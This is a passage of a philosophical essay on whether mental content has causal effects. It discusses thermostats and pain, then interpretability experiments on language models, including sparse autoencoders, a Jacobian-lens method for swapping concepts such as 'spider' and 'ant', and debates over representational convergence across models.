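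Some bacteria similarly contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere leads them down into the oxygen-poor water they need. The correspondence between magnetic north and the direction of this water is enough to guide them, even though magnetic north doesn't cause the lack of oxygen.

O'Brien concludes that structural resemblance, like that between a map and a town, can make content matter to behaviour. A familiar objection is that a structure resembles many things. He answers that the system's behaviour determines which of them the structure represents. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature of the surrounding air because of how the thermostat behaves. The resemblance then determines which temperature each shape of the strip represents.

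The thermostat supports a more modest conclusion than O'Brien's, that the strip's shape closes the circuit while its match with the room's temperature explains why the furnace tends to come on when the room is cold. If someone bends the strip by hand, much as researchers alter activations inside a language model, the circuit closes even though the strip no longer matches the room's temperature. The match is still relevant in a useful way, since we often mention people's beliefs to explain why their actions suit their circumstances. But Papineau could accept this kind of relevance, because the property that closes the circuit belongs to the vehicle.

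It is also unclear how the proposal applies to things that don't exist. Koch reads O'Brien as saying that a state has content because an object set off a process that changed how the creature is disposed to behave towards that object. She notes that this leaves most representations of fictional things unexplained, and perhaps those of abstract things too. O'Brien says a thermostat is a very simple example and that his solution may not extend to human minds.

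### Pain without effects

Papineau argues that experiences aren't contents, because experiences have effects and contents don't. Thomas Clark agrees that contents have no effects, but in *The Content Hypothesis* he proposes that experiences are contents and accepts that they therefore have no effects.

Clark starts by pointing out that someone who looks at a printed page sees letters, not propositions, and that someone who looked into Nadia's brain would find neurons but no redness or pain. He suggests that, as a general rule, we don't find the contents of our representations among the things they represent. Contents are real, but only for the system that has them, and they are nowhere in space. They therefore resemble abstract objects in having no location and no effects, but unlike an abstract object, Nadia's pain presumably starts and stops, and it belongs to her alone.

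On this account, simple qualities such as red are the contents of the brain's most basic representations. The brain doesn't form further representations of them, because that would start a regress, and people often have to act quickly. Clark thinks this explains why no one can describe red in simpler terms.

On one view, the neural states that carry mental content guide what people do, while pain only indicates that these processes are occurring. Pain therefore doesn't make anyone wince. When people say they eat chocolate because it tastes good, they are using shorthand for a complicated explanation involving nerves and muscles. Evolution selected the neural capacities, not the feelings that go with them. The advantage of this view is that it doesn't require anything non-physical to cause bodily movement.

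However, this view is hard to accept, because it implies that when Nadia tells her dentist that a tooth hurts, her pain plays no part in producing her words. The same is true when Clark writes that nothing is more immediately present than a stabbing pain, so it is unclear why his writing this is evidence that there is any pain. It is also odd to call pain an indicator if it has no effects. A fuel gauge is useful because the driver reads it and stops for petrol, but on this view Nadia's body responds to the neural state and not to the pain.

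Clark also has to explain why burns hurt and sugar tastes pleasant. If feelings have no effects, people would survive just as well if burns felt pleasant and sugar hurt. He could answer that a neural state guarantees its accompanying feeling, so the states that make people avoid burns could not have felt pleasant. This would fit his suggestion that having such experiences may follow from being a certain kind of representational system. But if neural states guarantee feelings, feelings may be grounded in them, and Pautz's tests could count pain as a cause of wincing after all.

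## What interpretability experiments find inside language models

Researchers cannot easily test in a brain whether content affects behaviour. No one can replace Nadia's thought of beer with a thought of milk, leave the rest of her brain as it was, and see whether she still gets off the sofa. Researchers can try something similar in a language model because they can read and change every number in it, but they first have to find out which numbers to change.

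### Concepts as directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token in a series of steps called layers. At each token's position, the model has an activation vector, a list of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. The vector encodes little more than which token is at that position in the first layer, but in the last layer it determines a score for every token that could come next.

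*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that single units in a network often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. This makes these vectors hard to interpret one number at a time, since a number that rises for blue things may rise for other things too. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed proportions among many numbers.

Suppose an activation vector is (2, 1, 3) and the direction for spiders is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their dot product measures how far the vector points in that direction, as in the model of the macaque face cells: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Adding twice the direction to the vector gives (3.2, 1, 4.6) and raises the dot product to 5.6. A concept corresponds to a direction when the dot product roughly tracks how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction makes the model's output more like what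 it would be if the concept were more strongly present.

This works for many concepts but not all. Some seem to correspond to curved surfaces or to several interacting directions, so Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation. It also explains how a model could represent more concepts than its vectors have numbers. Only two directions on a flat page can be at right angles to each other, but a vector with thousands of numbers has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use this room to represent extra concepts, which is why single units respond to unrelated concepts. The hypothesis is unproven, and units can respond to several concepts even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

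### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of activation vectors. It rebuilds each vector h by adding together a few entries from the dictionary, so that h ≈ Dz, where D contains the directions and z contains the amount of each. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

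The first term measures how much the rebuilt vector differs from the original. The second is the sum of the amounts in z, weighted by λ. This penalty pushes most of the amounts to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

For example, suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (3, 4). We can rebuild it exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first method and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one direction.

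The directions are unlabeled, so researchers (or other language models) look at the passages in which each direction is most active and infer what they have in common. For example, they would label a direction "Golden Gate Bridge" if it is active mainly in passages about the bridge. Since such a label is based on a correlation, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the direction removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating that direction alone introduces the concept, and whether the direction affects anything else.

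### Two meanings of "feature"

Researchers call these directions features, but they also use "feature" for the properties the directions stand for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes names part of a network and sometimes something like a curve or positive sentiment. Williams had argued in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, that this confuses a representation's vehicle with its content. For example, the features a network uses to recognise animals may be fur and feathers, which belong to the animals, while a feature that is active in the tenth layer belongs to the network.

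The ambiguity affects even simple claims. "The model has more features than dimensions" could mean that it represents many properties or that it uses many directions. One of these could be true and the other false, since a model might use several directions for one property. Williams and colleagues recommend asking separately what contents a model represents and what vehicles carry them.

David Chalmers points out that talk of features hides differences between kinds of content. A model might represent Paris, or it might represent that Paris is the capital of France. How a model would build the second kind of representation from the first is an open question.

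### Finding the direction for a word

A sparse autoencoder finds directions first, and people name them afterwards. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study that works the other way round. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with a word and look for the direction that makes a model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses one matrix (a table of numbers) for each layer:

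J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

- h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token position t.
- h(final, t′) is the last layer's activation vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one.
- ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) is a matrix of how quickly each number in the last layer's vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. Mathematicians call such a matrix a Jacobian.
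- E is the average over all such pairs of positions and over a thousand prompts.
- J(ℓ) is the resulting matrix for layer ℓ.

Averaging over prompts is important because a matrix calculated from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with whatever it was doing with that word in that prompt.

To read an activation vector h, the researchers calculate:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

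Multiplying h by J(ℓ) estimates what h would contribute to the last layer. The function "norm" rescales the result, the model's matrix W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "softmax" converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Each token also has a lens vector, which is its row of the matrix W · J(ℓ). This vector is the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token.

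In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mostly predict the next token. In the layers between, they often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the output. In one test, the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the readout contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order.

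### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word could appear in a readout without contributing to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues test whether it contributes by swapping the amounts of two lens vectors in an activation. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call this kind of experiment "a dream for neuroscientists" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

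To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V. They then calculate:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c is a pair of coordinates that measure how much of each lens vector the activation contains. V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the best-fitting pair even when the two vectors are not at right angles. The function σ swaps the coordinates, and h′ is the new activation vector.

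Suppose the coordinates are (3, 0.2), so that the activation contains a lot of "spider" and very little "ant". Swapping them to (0.2, 3) subtracts 2.8 times the spider vector from the activation and adds 2.8 times the ant vector. If these two vectors were the first two axes of a four-number activation, (3, 0.2, 5, −1) would become (0.2, 3, 5, −1). In a real model, the lens vectors are spread over many numbers, but the part of the activation at right angles to both of them still stays the same.

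The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and its top answer was 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout from the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model at every token position, the top answer changed to 6.

Other swaps changed a rhyme and an answer in Chinese. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally ended the couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the couplet ended with "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. When they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger". When they replaced these with "long" and "longer",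 the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

The swap often fails. It was tested on 50 questions that each needed one unspoken intermediate step, and replacements were chosen at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top output in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tested the same swap on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China, which suggests that several processes use the same direction. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when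 the activation contained little of the original lens vector, so there was little to exchange.

### Ruling out other explanations

Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17 per cent. If the ant vector already contained some of the direction for "6", the swap would insert the answer directly, without the model using the concept of an ant to reach it, and both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth. The difference in depth is therefore good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

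Another possibility is that any direction associated with spiders would work as well as the lens vector. To test this, the researchers derived a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's activations over several prompts that implied the concept in different ways, and then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each of these vectors into a part that they could build from at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part on a separate set of 90 questions:

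| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Trials in which the expected answer came top |
|---|---|---|
| The two words' lens vectors | not applicable | 60% |
| The part built from lens vectors | about 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The smaller part of the concept's representation, which lies along the lens vectors, had most of the effect on the model's answer. The larger part had some effect too, but nearly all of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept the concept's lens coordinates from changing in response. The larger part therefore affects the answer mainly by changing those coordinates.

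The results were similar when the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping lens vectors put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The researchers also split an independently derived vector into the part they could build from lens vectors and the remainder. Swapping the first part had the same effect in 59 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. This result is less surprising, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effects on what the model says. That choice did not guarantee that the vectors would also affect steps the model never puts into words.

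### What the swap leaves alone

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few lens vectors. They compare it to a global workspace, which one theory in neuroscience describes as a shared channel that makes some information available to many specialised processes in the brain. About 25 lens vectors are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity.

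Many tasks don't seem to depend on the concepts that appear in a readout of a model's internal state. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it gave "Bonjour". But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the readout in all of these tasks, although the swap affected only some of them. Finding a concept in a readout therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

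In another experiment, the model had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the readout, and a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number instead, the model answered F before the swap and S after it. The model evidently had the count in some form in all three tasks, but it depended on the lens vectors only when answering the two questions.

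The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. The model did much better at mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

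### A replication on another model

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote part of the external commentary, repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, and calculated the lens from only 25 short prompts. Nanda writes that they replicated the core claims, but not all of their experiments worked. Those on several languages and on misspelled words did. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model reported thinking of, and asking it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be because his team made mistakes or because the model is less capable.

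The mixed results matter most for questions like the one about the spider. Swapping the intermediate concept at first seemed to work weakly on Qwen, but swapping the answer turned out to work better throughout. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. The direction for "Paris" could be roughly the sum of the directions for "France" and "capital city". The model could then reach the answer by adding the two, without first working out the country and then looking up its capital. The difference in depth that Gurnee and colleagues found is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but there is no comparable evidence for Qwen.

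Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that language models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure of the details, such as how the J-space is organised, and suspects some won't hold for other models.

Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". His team also found that this token and three similar ones tended to appear in the readout after ambiguous sentences, a pattern that an English vocabulary would have hidden. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun. When the researchers pushed its activations away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. They selected this example by hand, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect, so the stronger push may have disrupted the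 model in some other way.

### What the lens misses

The Chinese phrases illustrate the main limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The lens has one vector for each token, so it can't directly identify a concept that takes several tokens to express. They expect this to explain some of the failed swaps, since the model's direction for a concept may not match the direction for any single token. They developed an extension for longer words and phrases but think it needs improvement.

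The readout is also only a list. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", researchers can tell that all three concepts are present but not how the model combines them. The same list would fit both the thought that spiders have eight legs and the thought that eight spiders have legs. If the model represents whole propositions, the lens shows at most some of their parts.

Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or something real that they fail to recognise. They also don't know whether the early layers lack concepts of this kind or encode them in a way the lens can't read. They haven't found what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they have no general way to predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

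### More than one way to divide an activation

Sparse autoencoders aren't limited to single tokens, but the method doesn't determine which set of directions is the right one. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same model, one direction often becomes several, which they call feature splitting. For example, a direction that was active for the word "bank" in any context might be replaced by one for investment banks and another for river banks.

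An autoencoder that learns more directions doesn't always divide a model's activations more cleanly. It may learn one direction for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The first can then fail to respond to "short" because the second already includes the information that the word starts with S. Researchers call this feature absorption. As a result, a direction's label can look right in most passages and still be wrong for some words.

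According to Barez and colleagues, even two autoencoders with the same size, design and data often share fewer than half of their directions if they have different random starting points, although broader groups of related directions may be more stable. The example with three directions shows how this can happen. The vector (3, 4) is exactly 3 of one direction plus 4 of another, and also exactly 5 of a third. The penalty on z favours the second description because it is shorter, but the model may not use it.

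Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one correct division. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and a coarse dictionary may suit one purpose while a fine one suits another. This is a reasonable reply to feature splitting, but it doesn't explain the effect of random starting points, because two autoencoders of the same size, trained in the same way, don't serve different purposes.

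The Jacobian lens has a version of this problem. It has more vectors than an activation has numbers, so many combinations of them can produce the same activation, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of 25 vectors is somewhat arbitrary. The swaps are less affected. Once the researchers have picked two lens vectors that point in different directions, only one pair of coordinates fits best, however one divides up the rest of the activation. A successful swap therefore shows the effect of that particular change, but not that the spider vector is the only vehicle for the concept of a spider. Most of the variance in the concept vectors that the researchers derived without the lens lies outside the J-space.

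### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods describe an activation in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it rebuilds the activation from text instead of from a short list of feature strengths. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have preserved much of the information in it.

Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relations and concepts that take several words, which their own lens can't. The methods also require much more computation and are more likely to confabulate, meaning that the text may include plausible details that have no basis in the activation. An accurate phrase could supply most of the information needed to rebuild the activation, while an invented phrase next to it barely affected the result.

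In many related methods, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to answer questions about the original's activations. A copy usually works better than a different model, which suggests that the model already has some of what it needs to interpret its own activations. But fluent, correct answers don't prove that the copy is reading the activations. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that it is possible to pass standard tests of these methods without access to the original model's activations. In another 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading activations and asked them to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

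## Whether those findings favour one view of content for AI systems

Since replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a language model changed its answer from 8 to 6, it is tempting to conclude that content is a physical thing with effects. But what the researchers changed was a vector, and every view of content allows that a change of vehicle can change an answer. The philosophers who developed these views wrote before the experiment, so these entries are inferences about what they would say:

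| View | What the swap changes | Why the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Content is an abstract object | Which abstract content the model's state represents | The new state has different effects, whether or not its content has any |
| Content is an aspect of the thinker's state | An aspect of the model's state, if the model has the right kind of state | The new aspect, or the state it belongs to, has different effects |
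| Content is a label for a concrete state | The state, and therefore the label that fits it | The new state has different effects |

A failed swap wouldn't have decided between the views either. If the answer had stayed at 8, the researchers could have concluded that they had found the wrong vehicle, or only part of it.

An experiment that separated content from its vehicle would have to change one while holding the other fixed. Harding says in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that content supervenes on its vehicle, meaning that it can't change unless the vehicle does. On theories that fix content by a state's history, however, two models could by coincidence have the same weights and vectors but represent different things because they were trained differently. The two models would still respond to every prompt in the same way, so no behavioural test would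 reveal the difference.

### Directions for things that don't exist

People write about Santa, unicorns and round squares, so a language model may well have a direction for each. Its direction for unicorns would be a concrete pattern, although nothing has the property of being a unicorn. Nothing could even have the property of being a round square. A defender of abstract contents might argue that these directions must represent abstract properties, since there is nothing concrete for them to represent.

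But the direction is only a vehicle, and Nadia's thought of a unicorn has a vehicle too. Philosophers who agree that she has such a thought still disagree about what kind of thing its content is, and they can disagree about the model in the same way.

The model's case is less clear than hers in one respect. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways scientists use the word "representation". In the most permissive sense, a state represents anything it carries information about. The paper points out that this sense fits imagination and hallucination badly, because it is unclear what sensory data an imagined scene would depend on. In a language model, a direction for unicorns does depend on something real: the word "unicorn" and the words that tend to appear near it. So perhaps the direction represents that word rather than unicorns.

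The same doubt arises about colours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues gave three models trained on text prompts containing colour words, then compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. So systems that have never received any light contain patterns arranged somewhat like the colours people see. If no surface has those colours, these physical systems might seem to represent properties that nothing has.

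Williams points out that there may be a simpler explanation. The way people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy" reflects how the colours are related, so the models may be exploiting a match with how the words are used rather than with the colours. As with the brain patterns in V4, even a perfect match with the colours wouldn't show that a pattern represents the redness that ripe tomatoes seem to have.

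### One model, many copies

Companies run many copies of a language model at once. Suppose a thousand copies are all working out how many legs a spider has. If a content is a concrete state with one location, no two copies have the same content. This objection to the concrete-state view is an inference from how companies use these models, but it resembles Frege's argument that thoughts can't be ideas in individual minds.

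The objection applies to stored information as well as to what a copy is doing at the moment. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, such as the beliefs people keep while asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, activations encode the occurrent attitudes and weights encode the dispositional ones. Each copy has its own activations, and the company may store the weights in many places.

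Defenders of the Aspect View can reply, as they do about people, that the copies have a thousand tokens of one type. The reply works better for copies, because two copies that receive the same prompt under the same conditions can go through the same series of numbers, whereas Sacchi doubted that a botanist's thought and a layman's are often of exactly the same type. The objection therefore refutes only the claim that a *shared* content is one located state, which the defenders discussed earlier don't make. It leaves open whether the type is an abstract object, as Pitt thinks, or whether sharing a type is just being alike.

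A computer uses patterns of electric charge to represent numbers. Engineers can store the same number in several formats, each with a different pattern of charges, and can divide one copy's calculation among several chips. So a researcher who says that a certain vector carries the concept of an ant is describing the vehicle by its type. This doesn't make the vehicle abstract, any more than using the number 20 to describe the air in Nadia's kitchen makes the air abstract. But it means that the researcher has not identified one concrete thing as the content.

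### No single pattern

Researchers who train two sparse autoencoders on the same model often get different sets of directions. Directions also differ between models. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, discuss embeddings, which are vectors that stand for items such as words or pictures. If engineers train word embeddings twice, with the same data and the same algorithm, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, because training starts from random vectors. For example:

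| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| kitten | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the second run, every vector is rotated 90 degrees from its direction in the first, but the dot products are the same. In both runs, the dot product is 0.8 for "cat" and "kitten", 0 for "cat" and "truck", and −0.6 for "kitten" and "truck". Ramidi and Scharp conclude that a vector carries information about meaning only through its relations to other vectors.

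Harding uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion. A single activation vector carries no information by itself, because information depends on what other values the vector could have taken and on some way of decoding them. In the same way, a fuel gauge with its needle glued at the halfway mark carries no information about the tank, even when the tank is half full.

This is good evidence against identifying the content *cat* with the vector (1, 0). It suggests that a vector's place in a larger arrangement matters more than its coordinates. But that arrangement could be a concrete feature of one model, which fits the Aspect View, or an abstract structure that many models share. Someone who treats contents as labels can say that "cat" labels whichever vector has the right place in each model.

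The lack of a unique decomposition may be most awkward for Egan, who holds that contents depend on a scientist's purposes but vehicles don't. If Williams and colleagues are right that the best way to divide up a network depends on researchers' aims, the choice of vehicles also depends partly on purposes, and Egan's contrast is less sharp. She could answer that a successful swap shows a direction has effects, however researchers divide up the rest of the activation.

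### Models that become alike

Different models may also come to represent things in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to each input. To compare two representations, they look at which inputs each one treats as similar:

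K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

K is called a kernel, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product. The two training runs with "cat", "kitten" and "truck" have different vectors but exactly the same kernel.

Huh and colleagues measure how alike two kernels are by comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "kitten", "dog" and "tiger" in one model, and "kitten", "dog" and "mouse" in another. Two of the three neighbours match, so the score for "cat" is 2/3. The overall score is the average over all items.

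Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tests were more alike than those that did badly. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models by giving the language models captions from Wikipedia and the vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions tended to match a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. Huh and colleagues think this happens because pictures and text both come from one underlying reality, so models trained on either gradually recover its structure.

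This hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. The "reality" it refers to is the set of events that produce the data, together with their probabilities. Those events could all be concrete, so the hypothesis leaves open whether properties can exist without instances.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity can make large models look more alike than they are. One reason is that larger models usually have longer vectors. On some common measures, the score that unrelated models get by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of each vector and n is the number of items. Another reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each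 have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the best chance score will usually be higher for the deeper models.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that, for instance, captions no longer matched their pictures, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling typically produced. The measures that compare whole arrangements then showed little of the earlier convergence. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, even between language and vision models, though the distances between neighbours did not match. Chance has less effect on the neighbour score. With n items and k neighbours for each, the expected score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), which is 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items.

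Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items they represent as near each other. This name is also misleading, because it refers to Aristotle's account of relations, not his view that universals exist only in things.

Later work has not settled how strong the convergence is. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank standards of similarity in a single order. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement by the top standard, but that the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, which is near the bottom. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but doubts that the models and their capacity can fully explain it, since a representation also depends on the data the model receives.

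A defender of abstract contents might say that models converge because the same contents are there for all of them to find, just as mathematicians in different countries may find the same theorem. But a shared cause would explain the convergence equally well. Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is good evidence of a shared structure, but they reject the Platonic interpretation for reasons of this kind. The structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions in which people live on Earth.

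Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, that similarity between models does not determine what either represents. A kernel compares vectors with other vectors, not with the world. If two models arrange pictures of dogs in the same way, their states might represent dogs, a certain pattern of light, or dogs and some horses in poor light, so the disjunction problem remains. Similarly, two fuel gauges that always agree might both measure the fuel's volume or both measure its weight. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

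This seems right, and it would hold even if the convergence were perfect. But Landau and Keren go too far when they treat the findings of Gröger and colleagues as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. Shuffling removes similarity due to chance, but it doesn't help decide what two models represent when their similarity is real.

### What the experiments can test

Landau and Keren say that a fuller account would have to identify the vehicles, explain how they contribute to success and failure, and describe their causal role. Interpretability research can help with all of this. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a model's inputs:

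1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A researcher can test for information by training a probe, a separate program trained to predict the property from the activations. She can test for use by removing the information from an activation, leaving the rest unchanged, and seeing whether the model does worse. Misrepresentation matters because it helps to explain mistakes. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, that would explain the error, but this explanation requires BERT to have states that represent parts of speech and can do so wrongly.

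Harding's criteria fit the spider experiment fairly well. The word "spider" appeared in the readout, replacing it changed the answer, and with "ant" in its place, the model had the wrong animal for the clue about spinning webs. Other philosophers would change the criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats misrepresentation as redundant but requires beliefs to be coherent and the model to represent truth the same way across subjects. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general.

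Harding deliberately stipulates the task and so avoids a question that matters for theories of content, whether a model's states are about the world or only about text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) appeal to causes and history instead, and argue that some models, especially those adjusted using people's ratings of their answers, have the right kind of connection to the world.

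According to Williams, a theory based on matching structure must also require the model to exploit the match, because such matches are easy to find. One of the two conditions for exploiting it is that the relations between the model's internal states affect its processing. An experiment by Merullo and colleagues provides some evidence of this. They found a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts could take the model from "China" to "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

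The other condition is that the model's success depends on how well its states match the thing they supposedly represent, which requires a standard of success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams argues that a model's training determines which task it has. Training on text alone rewards the most likely next word, whether or not the sentence is true. Training on people's ratings rewards some answers partly because they are true, so it can give a model tasks about the world.

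Williams also suggests a way to test which match a model exploits. People may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the statistics of words can differ from the facts about capitals. Researchers could push a model's internal arrangement closer to one or the other and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did half of this in 2023 by pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates, which made two models worse at identifying the city's country. But they didn't make the corresponding change for the statistics of words, so the models might have been exploiting those instead.

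Completing the experiment would show whether a theory of this kind should assign the model contents about cities or about words. That would be progress in understanding what fixes content, but contents about cities could still be abstract objects, aspects of the model or labels.

The experiments could also show how vehicles combine, which a list of active concepts does not show. Chalmers points out that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a disaster has happened is very different from having a disaster as a goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which means recording a system's most important attitudes to propositions over time.

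Suppose researchers found that whenever a model represents that the fridge is cold, one part of its internal state represents *fridge* and another represents *cold*. That would support the theory that the model uses something like inner words. But it wouldn't show that the proposition has parts, because a proposition and a state can differ in structure, as Glauer warned about brains. Chalmers also allows for map-like states, whose contents might be sets of possible worlds or spatial structures.

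### If content requires consciousness

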